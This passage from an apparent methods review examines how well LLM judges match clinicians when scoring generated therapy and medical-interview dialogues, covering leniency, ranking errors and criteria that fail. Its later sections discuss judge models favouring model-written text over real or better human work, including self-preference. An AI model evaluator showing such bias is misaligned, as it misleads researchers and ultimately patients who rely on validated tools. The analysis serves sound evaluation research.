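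When the same clinicians compare two generators, however, their strictness cancels out, provided they are equally strict with both. The table shows the standard errors for variances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4:

| Design | Average quality of one generator | Difference between two generators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 clinicians, 50 dialogues per generator | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 clinicians, 100 dialogues per generator | 0.24 | 0.12 |
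| 4 clinicians, 50 dialogues per generator | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Each of the two larger designs requires twice as many ratings as the first. Adding clinicians is more useful for estimating average quality, while the comparison benefits more from adding dialogues. Studying rare harms also requires more dialogues, with additional clinicians rating only the dialogues that look doubtful.

By the ICC formula above, estimating agreement between clinicians to within 0.10, when the single-rater ICC is 0.60, takes about 157 dialogues with two clinicians, 99 with three, 71 with five and 56 with ten. The total number of ratings is lowest with three clinicians, at about 300. However many clinicians take part, the estimate needs at least about 44 dialogues.

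Adding clinicians also makes the reference ratings depend less on any one person's views. The 11 psychotherapists in *Mind Companion* provide a fairly broad professional opinion of ten pairs of replies, but little evidence about other replies. *EMSDialog* covers far more situations but reflects one professional's opinion. Resampling dialogues doesn't measure how much the result depends on which clinicians took part, because the same clinicians appear in every draw. If one clinician's ratings greatly change the result, the study needs more clinicians.

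A study can also have all its clinicians rate some dialogues and split the rest among them. With 420 ratings, three clinicians could all rate the same 140 dialogues, or they could all rate 60 and split another 240, covering 300 in total. The shared 60 would show how far the clinicians agree, and would suit a formal test of replacement that requires at least three annotators on 50 to 100 items. The other 240 would provide more rare cases. If the researchers draw both sets at random, they can also use the ratings to correct the model's scores on dialogues no clinician has read, although the number of ratings needed depends on how well the model predicts clinicians' ratings.

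## Comparing the model's quality scores with clinicians': level, ranking and criterion

A model judge's quality scores can go wrong in several ways. They may all be too high, they may put dialogues or generators in the wrong order, or they may be sound on one criterion and worthless on another. A single agreement figure mixes these problems together, but researchers can check for each of them with the same set of ratings:

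| Question | Plot | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Are the scores at the right level? | The model's score minus the clinicians', against the average of the two, with one point per dialogue | Mean difference with its interval, and mean absolute difference |
| Is the order right? | The model's score against the clinicians', with a colour for each generator | Rank correlation across dialogues, within each generator, and across the generators' averages |
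| Which criteria fail? | The same plots, drawn for each criterion | The same statistics, with a row for each criterion |

Statisticians call the plot of differences a Bland–Altman plot. If its points form a level band above zero, the judge is lenient by a constant amount, and subtracting that amount corrects the scores. If the band slopes downwards, the judge is most lenient towards the dialogues that clinicians find worst, so subtracting a constant isn't enough.

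### Scores that are too high

Kamber and colleagues built a therapy chatbot and compared its replies, written by GPT-5.2, with what human therapists had said at the same points in real sessions. Their 11 psychotherapists and a model judge, o3-mini (released in 2025), scored the same ten pairs of replies from 1 to 7:

| Criterion | GPT-5.2, experts | GPT-5.2, judge | Therapist, experts | Therapist, judge |
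|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 5.45 | 6.60 | 3.91 | 4.20 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 5.23 | 6.50 | 3.49 | 4.40 |
| Collaboration | 5.41 | 6.50 | 3.28 | 3.90 |
| Nothing counterproductive | 5.10 | 7.00 | 3.38 | 5.40 |
| Overall | 5.30 | 6.65 | 3.52 | 4.47 |

The judge's overall scores were too high by 1.35 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 points for the human therapists. The judge gave all ten GPT-5.2 replies a perfect 7 for containing nothing counterproductive. Reporting only its overall score of 6.65 would make these replies seem nearly flawless, while the psychotherapists found them fairly good.

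Kiuchi and colleagues tested four models from 2026 as judges: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The 18 sessions came from three artificial counsellors, each paired with the same six client profiles. The first counsellor was GPT-4-turbo with a one-line instruction to be supportive and encouraging. The second was GPT-4-turbo with a structured prompt, which included an instruction to reflect the client's words back twice before each question. The third was Claude 3 Opus with the same structured prompt.

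Fifteen counselling experts, 11 of them with at least ten years' experience, rated the sessions without knowing which counsellor had conducted each one. Each judge scored every session three times. Experts and judges scored overall quality from 1 to 5, along with four criteria from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps clients find their own reasons to change. One criterion is partnership, or how far the counsellor shares control of the session with the client.

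| Criterion | Rater | GPT-4-turbo, one-line prompt | GPT-4-turbo, structured prompt | Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| Overall | GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 |
| Overall | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Overall | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.36 |
| Overall | Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.53 |
| Partnership | Experts | 2.09 | 3.20 | 2.96 |
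| Partnership | GPT-5.5 | 2.61 | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Partnership | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.50 | 4.42 | 3.72 |
| Partnership | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.00 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| Partnership | Fable 5 | 1.94 | 3.83 | 3.58 |

The model judges rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by an average of 1.17 points (Claude Opus 4.8) to 1.93 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash). On partnership, Opus's mean rating was almost the same as the experts', with a difference of −0.02.

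Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the mean difference. Gemini's partnership scores were only 0.46 points too high on average, but they were 0.59 too low for the one-line prompt and 1.22 too high for GPT-4-turbo with the structured prompt. Its mean absolute difference, which ignores the direction of each error, was 0.92.

### Getting the order right

All four judges ranked the three counsellors correctly on partnership. On overall quality, the experts rated GPT-4-turbo clearly lower with the one-line prompt than with the structured one. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 rated it almost half a point higher with the one-line prompt, and Opus rated the two versions nearly equally. Only Gemini ranked the one-line version last, but its scores for all three counsellors fell between 4.72 and 5.00.

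Subtracting GPT-5.5's average excess of 1.53 points wouldn't correct its ranking of the two prompts. The one-line prompt would still score higher than the structured prompt, at 3.08 against 2.61, while the experts gave them 2.39 and 3.22.

Kamber and colleagues are more optimistic about their judge, concluding that it is a reliable proxy for comparing systems because its rank correlations with the experts ran from 0.72 to 0.86 on the four scored criteria. But these figures probably pool the replies of GPT-5.2 and the human therapists. The study reports a p-value below 0.001 for the correlation of 0.72, which is possible with 20 replies but not with ten. The judge also gave every GPT-5.2 reply the same score on that criterion, so a correlation can't be calculated from those replies alone.

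Pooling the replies from GPT-5.2 and the therapists raises the correlation, because the experts and the judge both scored GPT-5.2 well above the therapists. If the published standard deviations describe the spread between replies, a judge that distinguished the two sources but couldn't rank the replies within either would still reach a correlation of about 0.52 on understanding. The reported 0.86 would then imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 within each source, which is still respectable but very uncertain with ten replies from each.

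The expert check also covered a much easier comparison than some the judge later made. The psychotherapists rated GPT-5.2 higher than the human therapists by 1.78 points. On the full set of 320 moments from therapy sessions, the judge gave GPT-5.2 an overall score of 6.53 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 6.47. The psychotherapists never rated Claude's replies, so we don't know whether the judge can rank two systems this close. Validating a ranking requires clinicians to rate the systems with close scores.

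### Criteria that fail

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* has enough ratings to compare criteria in detail. Its experts and four judges scored replies to 1,000 messages from people seeking support. The judges were GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, from 2025. The study averaged each system's scores over all the messages, then compared judge and experts on nine system averages, using a consistency ICC, which ignores a constant difference in level, and an absolute-agreement ICC. The table gives the range across the four judges:

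| Attribute | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC | Judge minus experts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
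| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges did best on guidance and informativeness, which the study classes as cognitive attributes. They ranked the systems about as well on empathy, an affective attribute, but their empathy scores were far too high.

The order on empathy is also uncertain despite Claude's high consistency ICC of 0.91, because the 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96. For informativeness, the ICC was 0.92, with an interval from 0.83 to 0.97. These intervals come from resampling the nine systems, so rating more messages would hardly narrow them.

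The study labels reliability as good, moderate or poor according to the width of each result's interval, so a higher ICC can receive a worse label. Claude's ICC of 0.73 for relevance counts as poor, while GPT-4o's 0.53 counts as moderate because its interval is slightly narrower.

The judges could have put the systems in the right order on safety despite the low figures, because the consistency ICC also falls when one rater spreads the scores less than the other. A judge that ranked the systems exactly as the experts did, but with every gap a fifth as large, would have a consistency ICC of only 0.38. That may have happened here, because o4-mini's average safety score was 4.97 out of 5, which leaves little room for differences. A rank correlation alongside the ICC would show whether the order was wrong or the scale was only compressed.

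In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at single dialogues instead of averages. They used six models to generate 6,000 motivational-interviewing sessions, and two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 of them, 20 from each model. The judges were GPT-5-Nano, from 2025, and GLM-5, from 2026. These are their correlations with the experts:

| Criterion | GLM-5 | GPT-5-Nano |
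|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a resolution | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Psychological depth | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Adherence to motivational interviewing | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Coherence | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Empathy | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With 120 dialogues, a correlation below about 0.18 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Meng and colleagues suggest that judges can assess properties that are easy to observe in a transcript, such as whether the conversation moves forward, but miss subtler ones. The judges scored most of the models high on naturalness and adherence, while the experts' scores varied more. For the dialogues GPT-5-Nano wrote, the experts' average naturalness score was 3.20 out of 5, compared with 4.39 from GPT-5-Nano itself and 4.81 from GLM-5.

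The strongest evidence that the judges failed comes from adherence. Their scores on it were almost unrelated to the experts' scores, and unreliable expert ratings can't explain this because the experts agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.79). The result is an exception to the pattern Kumar and colleagues found, in which a model agreed best with experts on the criteria where experts agreed with each other.

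The result for empathy is harder to interpret because the scores are too close together to correlate strongly. GLM-5 gave GPT-5-Nano's dialogues an average of 4.98, and the experts gave 4.97 and 4.95 to the dialogues of two other models.

The high ICCs for empathy in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* are also consistent with the near-zero correlation, because those ICCs compare nine systems, each averaged over about a thousand replies. A model's scores can identify which system tends to be more empathetic without reliably identifying which of two conversations is more empathetic.

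### Repeatability and accuracy

Researchers often run a judge several times and report that its scores hardly change. Kiuchi and colleagues could compare this repeatability with closeness to the experts. Here are the results for partnership:

| Judge | ICC between single runs | Mean absolute difference from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Fable 5 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
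| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

The ICCs are too similar to show which judge was most repeatable, but the judges' distances from the experts' scores differ by a factor of four. Gemini's ICC is high partly because it exaggerated the differences between counsellors, which made the variation between its runs small by comparison.

A judge's scores can also be perfectly repeatable but uninformative. GPT-5.5 scored empathy three times for each of the 12 sessions with the structured prompt, and all 36 scores were 4. The model's scores are too high compared with the experts' averages of 3.12 and 3.20 for the two counsellors, and because they are identical, they can't show which of the 12 sessions was the most empathic.

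Poor repeatability limits accuracy. In theory, a judge's correlation with any reference can't exceed the square root of its reliability. Gemini's single-run ICC for overall quality was 0.51, so one run could correlate with the experts at no more than about 0.71. Averaging several runs raises that limit but doesn't correct errors the judge makes in every run.

The experts' scores were much less consistent with one another than a model's repeated scores were. Their single-rater ICCs on the same criteria were only 0.20 to 0.26, apart from one criterion at 0.03. Averaging about nine experts per session raises the reliability from 0.20–0.26 to roughly 0.69–0.76. This average is a better guide to quality than the model's scores because it doesn't depend on one rater's habits.

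### Why judges score too high

The model judges in the Japanese study gave a written reason with each score. According to Kiuchi and colleagues, these reasons often listed a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick progress to a plan as strengths, while the experts complained of premature advice and shallow reflection of feelings. GPT-5.5's reasons sometimes mentioned formulaic wording and a lack of emotional depth, but its scores were still high. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its score, so these reasons are only a clue to how the models scored the dialogues.

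When asked afterwards for improvements, all four judges most often recommended deeper reflection, which the experts had found missing. The judges could evidently identify this weakness, although the prompt required two improvements and included deeper reflection in a short list of options.

Part of the gap in overall scores probably comes from the rubric, because the experts rated the counsellor's overall quality while the judges were instructed to rate its attitudes. On the judges' scale, 1 meant blaming the client, 2 a negative attitude, and 3 somewhat accepting and empathetic responses. A chatbot told to be supportive and encouraging can hardly score below 3 on that scale, even if its counselling is poor. In one session with the one-line prompt, the counsellor wished the client good luck by its fourth reply, and the rest of the conversation was thanks and encouragement. A judge that gave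 this session a high score for attitude was arguably following its instructions.

Another criterion, softening sustain talk, had no suitable score for sessions in which the behaviour couldn't occur. Sustain talk is what clients say in favour of staying as they are, and the simulated clients produced very little. Under the rubric, a counsellor who typically avoids emphasising sustain talk gets a 4, which is easy to achieve when the client produces none. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a 4 to every session with the one-line prompt, in every run. The experts averaged 2.87 for those sessions but hardly agreed with one another (the single-rater ICC was 0.03 across all 18 sessions). A "not applicable" option would work better for both the experts and the model.

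Each expert also read all three counsellors' sessions with the same client profile together, while the judges scored one session at a time. Reading a better session may have lowered the experts' scores for worse ones.

Reply length could also affect the ratings. In the Mind Companion study, GPT-5.2's replies averaged 84 words, compared with 30 for the therapists'. Kamber and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more structured replies may get higher ratings without being better therapy. This effect could raise the psychotherapists' ratings as well as the judge's, so it doesn't by itself explain why the judge's were higher.

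### Testing the remedies

Kiuchi and colleagues followed the usual advice and described what each whole-number score meant on every criterion, but their judges still scored overall quality more than a point too high. Such descriptions can't help if they describe the wrong thing.

*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, scored simulated therapy sessions with a detailed rubric. Its ICC with the average of 16 human raters was 0.96 for motivational interviewing and 0.93 for cognitive behavioural therapy. The median ICCs between each human rater and the average of the others were 0.94 and 0.88 respectively, so the model did at least as well as a typical rater.

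But only three of the 16 raters were physicians. The other 13 came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and the only stated requirement was English as a first language. The raters scored ten sessions of each therapy, and the study pooled the scores for all the criteria before calculating the ICC. The simulated therapists were also designed to range from novice to expert, which makes a high ICC easier to reach.

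For motivational interviewing, the model's ratings had a root-mean-square error of 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The same error would have given a much lower ICC if the sessions had been more alike. The study didn't include a judge without the rubric, so we can't tell from it how much the rubric helped.

More reasoning didn't correct the leniency either. When Kiuchi and colleagues raised three of their judges from low to maximum reasoning effort, the excess in overall scores rose from 0.83 to 1.17 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1.70 to 1.93 for Gemini, and barely changed for GPT-5.5.

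Giving the judge examples looks more promising, but the evidence is limited. Kamber and colleagues did this for only one criterion, whether a reply was consistent with acceptance and commitment therapy, the approach used in the sessions. They took the examples from a test whose answers experts had validated. The judge rated 100% of GPT-5.2's replies and 40% of the therapists' replies as consistent, close to the psychotherapist raters' 90% and 38%. No other criterion had as close a match for both sources. But this was also the only true-or-false criterion, so the simpler format may explain the closer match.

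Averaging several judges' scores reduces random error but not any bias the judges share. All four judges in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* scored empathy too high, so their average would be about 0.69 points too high. In the Japanese study, the average of the four judges would exceed the experts' overall scores by 1.50 points, which is worse than using Claude Opus 4.8 alone.

Agreement between model judges doesn't show that they agree with clinicians, because the judges may share the same errors. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Nano and GLM-5 ranked the six generators similarly, with the same four on top, and took this as confirmation of the ranking. But both judges' scores were almost unrelated to the experts' on four of the six criteria.

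A newer model may or may not score closer to the experts. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored empathy 0.82 points too high, and the four judges from 2026 scored it 0.42 to 0.99 points too high. The studies used different texts and raters, so these figures don't show a trend, but they do show that newer models can still score empathy too high. However, Claude Opus 4.8 came within 0.1 points of the experts' average level on two criteria. A result for one model, good or bad, may not hold for a later one, so researchers need to repeat the check whenever they change the model, the prompt or the settings.

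### From ranking systems to filtering dialogues

A judge that ranks systems correctly can still be a poor filter for single dialogues. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to ideal on informativeness at the level of systems, with a consistency ICC of 0.92 and scores on average 0.10 points below the experts'. But its mean squared error was 0.83, which means the differences between its scores and the experts' had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

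If the errors are independent, averaging 1,000 replies shrinks that 0.9 to about 0.03, which is why the system averages were so accurate. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large at every level, a filter that keeps every reply the model scores 4 or 5 would keep about a quarter of the replies that experts would give a 3 and discard about a third of those they would give a 4. Some of this error comes from the experts' own ratings, but all of it affects a researcher who is choosing which replies to keep.

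The correlations in *StoryMI* are for single dialogues, so they apply more directly to filtering. Suppose a researcher keeps the half of the dialogues that GLM-5 scores highest. If the scores are roughly normal, about 68% of the kept dialogues would also be in the experts' top half for progress, 55% for adherence and 51% for empathy, compared with 50% if the dialogues were picked at random.

Even the 68% may be too high for a filter applied to one generator's output. Meng and colleagues calculated the correlations across six generators of very different quality, whose average scores from GLM-5 ranged from 2.59 to 4.78. Much of the correlation may come from GLM-5 giving the weak generators low scores, which doesn't help a researcher choose among dialogues from a single generator.

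Filtering is easier when the bad dialogues are very bad. The judge in *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* also scored 133 transcripts of counselling videos labelled as high or low quality. With a cut-off between 2 and 3, it classified 91.7% of them correctly, compared with the 82.7% that would result from calling every video good, since 110 had the high label. The published figures imply that the judge identified 18 of the 23 poor sessions.

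Researchers who plan to filter dialogues by the model's scores should have clinicians rate dialogues from the generator they intend to use, including many with scores close to the cut-off. They can then report what share of the kept dialogues clinicians would reject, and what share of the discarded ones clinicians would keep.

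## Checking whether the model favours generated dialogue over real dialogue

Researchers who generate clinical dialogues usually want to know how close the dialogues come to real ones. A common approach is to mix the two kinds, have a model judge score them all, and report the difference in scores. This works only if the judge makes the same errors on both kinds. A judge that overrates only generated dialogue makes the generator look better than it is.

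Suppose clinicians give real dialogues an average of 8 and generated ones an average of 6. A model judge that gives real dialogues 7.5 and generated ones 7 has narrowed the gap but still rates real dialogue higher, and a large enough sample will make that order clear. If the judge instead gives real dialogues 7 and generated ones 7.5, it has reversed the clinicians' preference, and a larger sample will only make the wrong order look more certain.

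One number covers both cases. If $M$ is the judge's average score and $C$ the clinicians', for generated ($g$) and real ($r$) dialogues, then

$$F = (M_g - C_g) - (M_r - C_r)$$

is the judge's extra leniency towards generated dialogue. General score inflation cancels out. Both judges above favour generated dialogue, by 1.5 and 2.5 points. In the study by Kamber and colleagues, $F$ was 0.40 for GPT-5.2's replies compared with the human therapists'. The psychotherapists in that study already preferred GPT-5.2, so the judge widened a gap that was there.

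### High agreement with the gap missing

The usual agreement statistics can miss this kind of favouritism completely. In this invented example, clinicians and a judge score one real and one generated dialogue on each of five topics, from 1 to 10:

| Topic | Real, clinicians | Real, judge | Generated, clinicians | Generated, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
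| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The judge ranks the dialogues within each group, real and generated, in the same order as the clinicians. Its quadratically weighted kappa with them is 0.89 in each group and 0.89 for all ten dialogues together, and its average score across the ten matches theirs. But on every topic the clinicians score the real dialogue two points higher than the generated one, while the judge gives both the same score, so $F$ is 2.

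Weighted kappa is high because scores vary much more within each group of dialogues than between the two groups. Plain kappa would be low for this particular judge, which never gives the clinicians' exact score, but researchers seldom use plain kappa for a ten-point scale. It is safer to report the clinicians' and the model's average scores separately for real and generated dialogues.

### The CoRPS-Dial comparison

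Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, did report them separately. Their system, CoRPS-Dial, generates interviews that take place before a patient sees a heart specialist. One copy of the model Qwen3-32B plays a patient with a profile from a real consultation, and another plays a doctor who asks the questions that clinical guidelines require. The researchers had 256 real interviews from a hospital's cardiology department for comparison.

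Three experts scored 50 real and 50 generated dialogues from 1 to 10 on four criteria. These were whether doctor and patient stayed in role, whether the doctor asked the required questions in a sensible order, whether the facts stayed consistent, and whether the text was free of errors. DeepSeek-v2, a model from 2024, scored the same dialogues three times. The averages for the four criteria fell in these ranges:

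| Rater | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 9.67 to 10 | 7.51 to 8.49 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 8.78 to 9.18 | 8.40 to 9.06 |

The experts rated real dialogue at least 1.18 points higher than generated dialogue on every criterion, and Li, Guo and colleagues report a gap of up to 2.0 points. The model judge's gap was smaller and can't have exceeded 0.78 points on any criterion. Its score ranges for real and generated dialogue overlap, so it could have rated generated dialogue higher on a single criterion, but the researchers don't report this. They conclude that model judges underestimate subtle faults that people notice.

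The judge's leniency towards generated dialogue explains only part of the narrowing. Much of it comes from the real dialogues, which the judge scored at least 0.49 points lower than the experts did on every criterion.

The researchers also report strong agreement between experts and judge on all four criteria, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is hard to reconcile with the averages. On at least one criterion the real dialogues averaged 10, the maximum, so every expert must have given every real dialogue a 10. Kappa is zero at best when one rater always gives the same score. To get a strong kappa, the researchers would have had to group the scores into broader categories or pool real and generated dialogues, and they describe neither. Grouping could hide the gap, because a 10 and an 8 would agree if both counted as "good".

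In a second comparison in the same paper, people scored CoRPS-Dial's dialogues alongside those of five simplified versions of the system, on the same four criteria. CoRPS-Dial averaged between 9.17 and 9.56, compared with 7.51 to 8.49 when it was scored alongside real dialogues. The simplest version averaged as little as 5.84 on one criterion, so raters may have scored CoRPS-Dial higher because they were comparing it with weaker systems rather than with real consultations. The samples or the raters may also have differed between the two comparisons.

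In that second comparison, DeepSeek-v2's average ratings for CoRPS-Dial were within 0.15 points of the human averages on every criterion. A researcher who validated the judge only on those dialogues would have thought it nearly perfect and had no warning of how it would rate real ones. The judge's one large error in the comparison was on dialogues in which a single model wrote both speakers' lines. It gave them 8.84 for asking the required questions in order, while people gave them 6.28.

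Li, Guo and colleagues don't say whether the experts knew which dialogues were real. With whole-number scores, an average of 9.67 or more means that at least two thirds of the ratings were a perfect 10. In the published scoring guide, a 10 for required questions means an interview with no omission, no repetition and nothing out of order. Most interviews in a busy cardiology department are probably not that tidy. Experts who knew that a dialogue was real may have scored it generously, and a real patient can easily score well on staying in role. In that case, part of the gap that the judge appeared to miss came from how the experts scored, not from a difference in quality between the dialogues.

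Hiding the labels might not have concealed which dialogues were generated. The generated dialogues averaged about 1,570 words in a sample of 256, compared with 670 for the real ones, and their number of turns varied much less.

### Looking for an outright reversal

To show that a model reverses clinicians' preference between real and generated dialogue, a study needs clinicians and the model to rate the same dialogues of both kinds. Studies that seem to show a reversal often have only half of these ratings.

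Qiu and Lan (2024), in *Interactive Agents*, generated 1,000 Chinese counselling sessions called SimPsyDial, with GPT-4 as both counsellor and client. They compared these with 550 real sessions using a questionnaire about the working alliance. Qwen1.5-110B, another model from 2024, filled in the questionnaire three times for each session:

| Part of the questionnaire | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
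| Agreement on goals | 5.51 | 6.05 |
| Agreement on tasks | 5.70 | 6.19 |
| Bond | 5.81 | 5.95 |

The judge gave the generated sessions higher average scores than the real ones on all three measures. The real sessions' scores varied much more, though, so the difference is less consistent between individual sessions than the averages suggest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen generated session would score higher than a randomly chosen real one about 75% of the time on goals and 61% of the time on bond.

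Qiu and Lan take the higher scores as a sign of a stronger working alliance. But the paper has no clinician scores for these sessions, so we can't tell whether clinicians would share the model's preference. In another test, three professional counsellors chose between replies from competing chatbots. GPT-4o's choices matched theirs 64.4% of the time, and those of Qwen1.5-110B, which had scored the sessions, matched less often.

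NoteChat is a system that writes doctor–patient conversations from clinical notes. In *NoteChat*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) had medical practitioners, members of the public and GPT-4 rank conversations based on 50 notes. Each ranking compared three generated versions, from NoteChat, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. All three groups put NoteChat first and ChatGPT last. The members of the public first read a human-written conversation as an example of good quality, but nobody ranked it. The rankings therefore can't show whether GPT-4 prefers generated dialogue to real dialogue, or rates the two closer together than people do.

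CoRPS-Dial may be a clearer example because of how it produces its dialogues. Before any expert saw them, a small model, GLM-4-9B, scored each one on the same four criteria. A model then rewrote parts of those that averaged below 7.2, the average GLM-4-9B had given the real dialogues. The finished dialogues must therefore mostly have scored above that average, while the experts scored them at least a point below the real dialogues. GLM-4-9B probably rated the generated dialogues higher than the real ones, contrary to the experts, although Li, Guo and colleagues don't publish its final scores.

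This kind of selection may also have influenced DeepSeek-v2's ratings. The generated dialogues had been rewritten to remove whatever one model judge marked down, but the real ones had not. A second judge that applied similar criteria would then find fewer faults in the generated dialogues.

There is better evidence of reversal outside medicine. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested recent models on tasks from the research group's own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024, later published in *PNAS*) found that language models favour text written by language models. Neither result concerns clinical dialogue, but both are good reasons to test for the same error there.

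### A model's own text, or any model's text

Self-preference, in the strict sense, means that a model favours text it wrote itself. This could happen because the text matches what the model would have produced, or because the model recognises its own style. Self-preference in this sense can't explain the CoRPS-Dial result, where DeepSeek-v2 judged dialogues written by Qwen3-32B, or the SimPsyDial scores, where a Qwen model judged dialogues written by GPT-4.

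Two other results also count against the idea that models favour their own dialogues. GPT-4 ranked NoteChat's conversations above its own, although NoteChat ran on the older GPT-3.5. In the study by Meng and colleagues, GPT-5-Nano and GLM-5, a model from a different company, both scored the naturalness of GPT-5-Nano's dialogues far too high, but GLM-5's scores were higher. GLM-5 may be more lenient in general, so this second result is only weak evidence.

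*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses the evidence in *AI-AI Bias* by comparing which models wrote the texts with which models chose them. It finds that the models share a preference for model-written text, but detects no additional preference for their own. True self-preference still can't be safely ruled out, because other researchers have reported it and the Epoch AI result concerns models' own output.

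In clinical studies, many researchers choose a judge model from a different company than the generator, hoping to avoid bias. This is a sensible precaution against self-preference, but neither it nor a panel of several models corrects for a preference that all the models share.

### Length

Longer text often gets better ratings, and generated dialogues are often longer. In the CoRPS-Dial study, the generated dialogues had more than twice as many words as the real ones. If the judge gave higher scores for length or detail, this would raise its ratings of the generated dialogues.

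But generated dialogue isn't always longer. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 real sessions of prolonged exposure therapy with 200 generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, clients describe the traumatic event in detail, often at great length. Utterances averaged 68.7 words in the real sessions and 22.9 in the generated ones. Their length also varied far more in the real sessions, with a standard deviation of 135.9 words compared with 18.5.

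The researchers' rank test for average utterance length gave the highest value the test can produce, to three digits. This means that practically every real session in the test had longer utterances, on average, than every generated one. A judge could therefore separate the two kinds of session almost perfectly by utterance length alone, without understanding the therapy.

SimPsyDial shows a third pattern. Its sessions average 13 exchanges, compared with 40 in the real ones, but their utterances are longer. A researcher therefore has to measure both total length and utterance length before deciding which way length could bias the judge. In exposure therapy, a judge that rewards long utterances would favour the real sessions.

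### Polish and transcription noise

Generated text is fluent and free of slips, while a transcript of a real conversation has hesitations, repetitions, interruptions and mistakes by the transcription software. A model judge may rate these features as poor communication, even though a clinician would barely notice them.

Li, Guo and colleagues removed much of the noise from the real cardiology dialogues. Six people checked the transcripts against the recordings, and the researchers then took out filler words and remarks with no clinical content. DeepSeek-v2 still scored the cleaned dialogues lower than the experts did, so noise of that kind can't explain the whole result. Even after this cleaning, consecutive utterances were less similar in meaning in the real dialogues than in the generated ones (similarity scores of 0.54 and 0.59), which a judge might mistake for a lack of coherence.

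Cleaning can also remove remarks that matter. The researchers' examples of text to delete include a patient asking how the doctor is today. This may be noise in a heart clinic, but in counselling such remarks help to build trust. Removing them makes a real session more like a generated one, so comparing the two becomes a weaker test of realism.

### Rubrics that reward textbook behaviour

Many rubrics describe an ideal session. Generators follow instructions based on the same ideal, so their dialogues can score well by doing what the rubric lists, even where a good clinician would do something else.

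The practitioners who compared NoteChat's conversations with real ones complained that the generated conversations contained too much of the clinical note. Patients gave exact drug doses and described their scans in technical language. In GPT-4's versions, the doctor sometimes began by reciting the patient's medical history, which a doctor normally has to ask about. Conversations with these faults would score well on a criterion such as "covers all relevant information". On one measure of word overlap with the note, human-written conversations scored 35 out of 100, NoteChat's 37 and GPT-4's 53, so the least natural conversations could get the best marks for completeness.

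Generated clients are also too easy to treat. *CounselTraj* compares four generated datasets with three that people helped to make. When trained counsellors act out sessions, the clients start with short statements, say more as the session develops, and often reply with a brief answer or a sound of agreement. Generated clients tend to explain everything at the start, give few short answers, and more often express improvement or ask for advice. The generated datasets averaged between 6 and 18 exchanges per session, while the others averaged about 36 to 38.

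PsyDial, one of the three datasets, is almost an experiment because the counsellors' words are real but a model rewrote the clients' words to protect their privacy. Its clients resemble the generated ones, which suggests that the model, rather than the counsellors, made them so cooperative and talkative.

Gong and colleagues found similar differences in how clients recover. In SimPsyDial, 84.2% of clients end in a positive mood, compared with 67.3% in a dataset of real peer-support chats. Nearly half of the counsellor's turns in SimPsyDial are suggestions, compared with 14.5% in the real chats. The real chats are in English and the supporters weren't professional counsellors, so the comparison is rough. Still, the frequent suggestions are a plausible reason for SimPsyDial's high scores on goals and tasks, because a client who keeps accepting suggestions is almost by definition agreeing with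 the counsellor on both.

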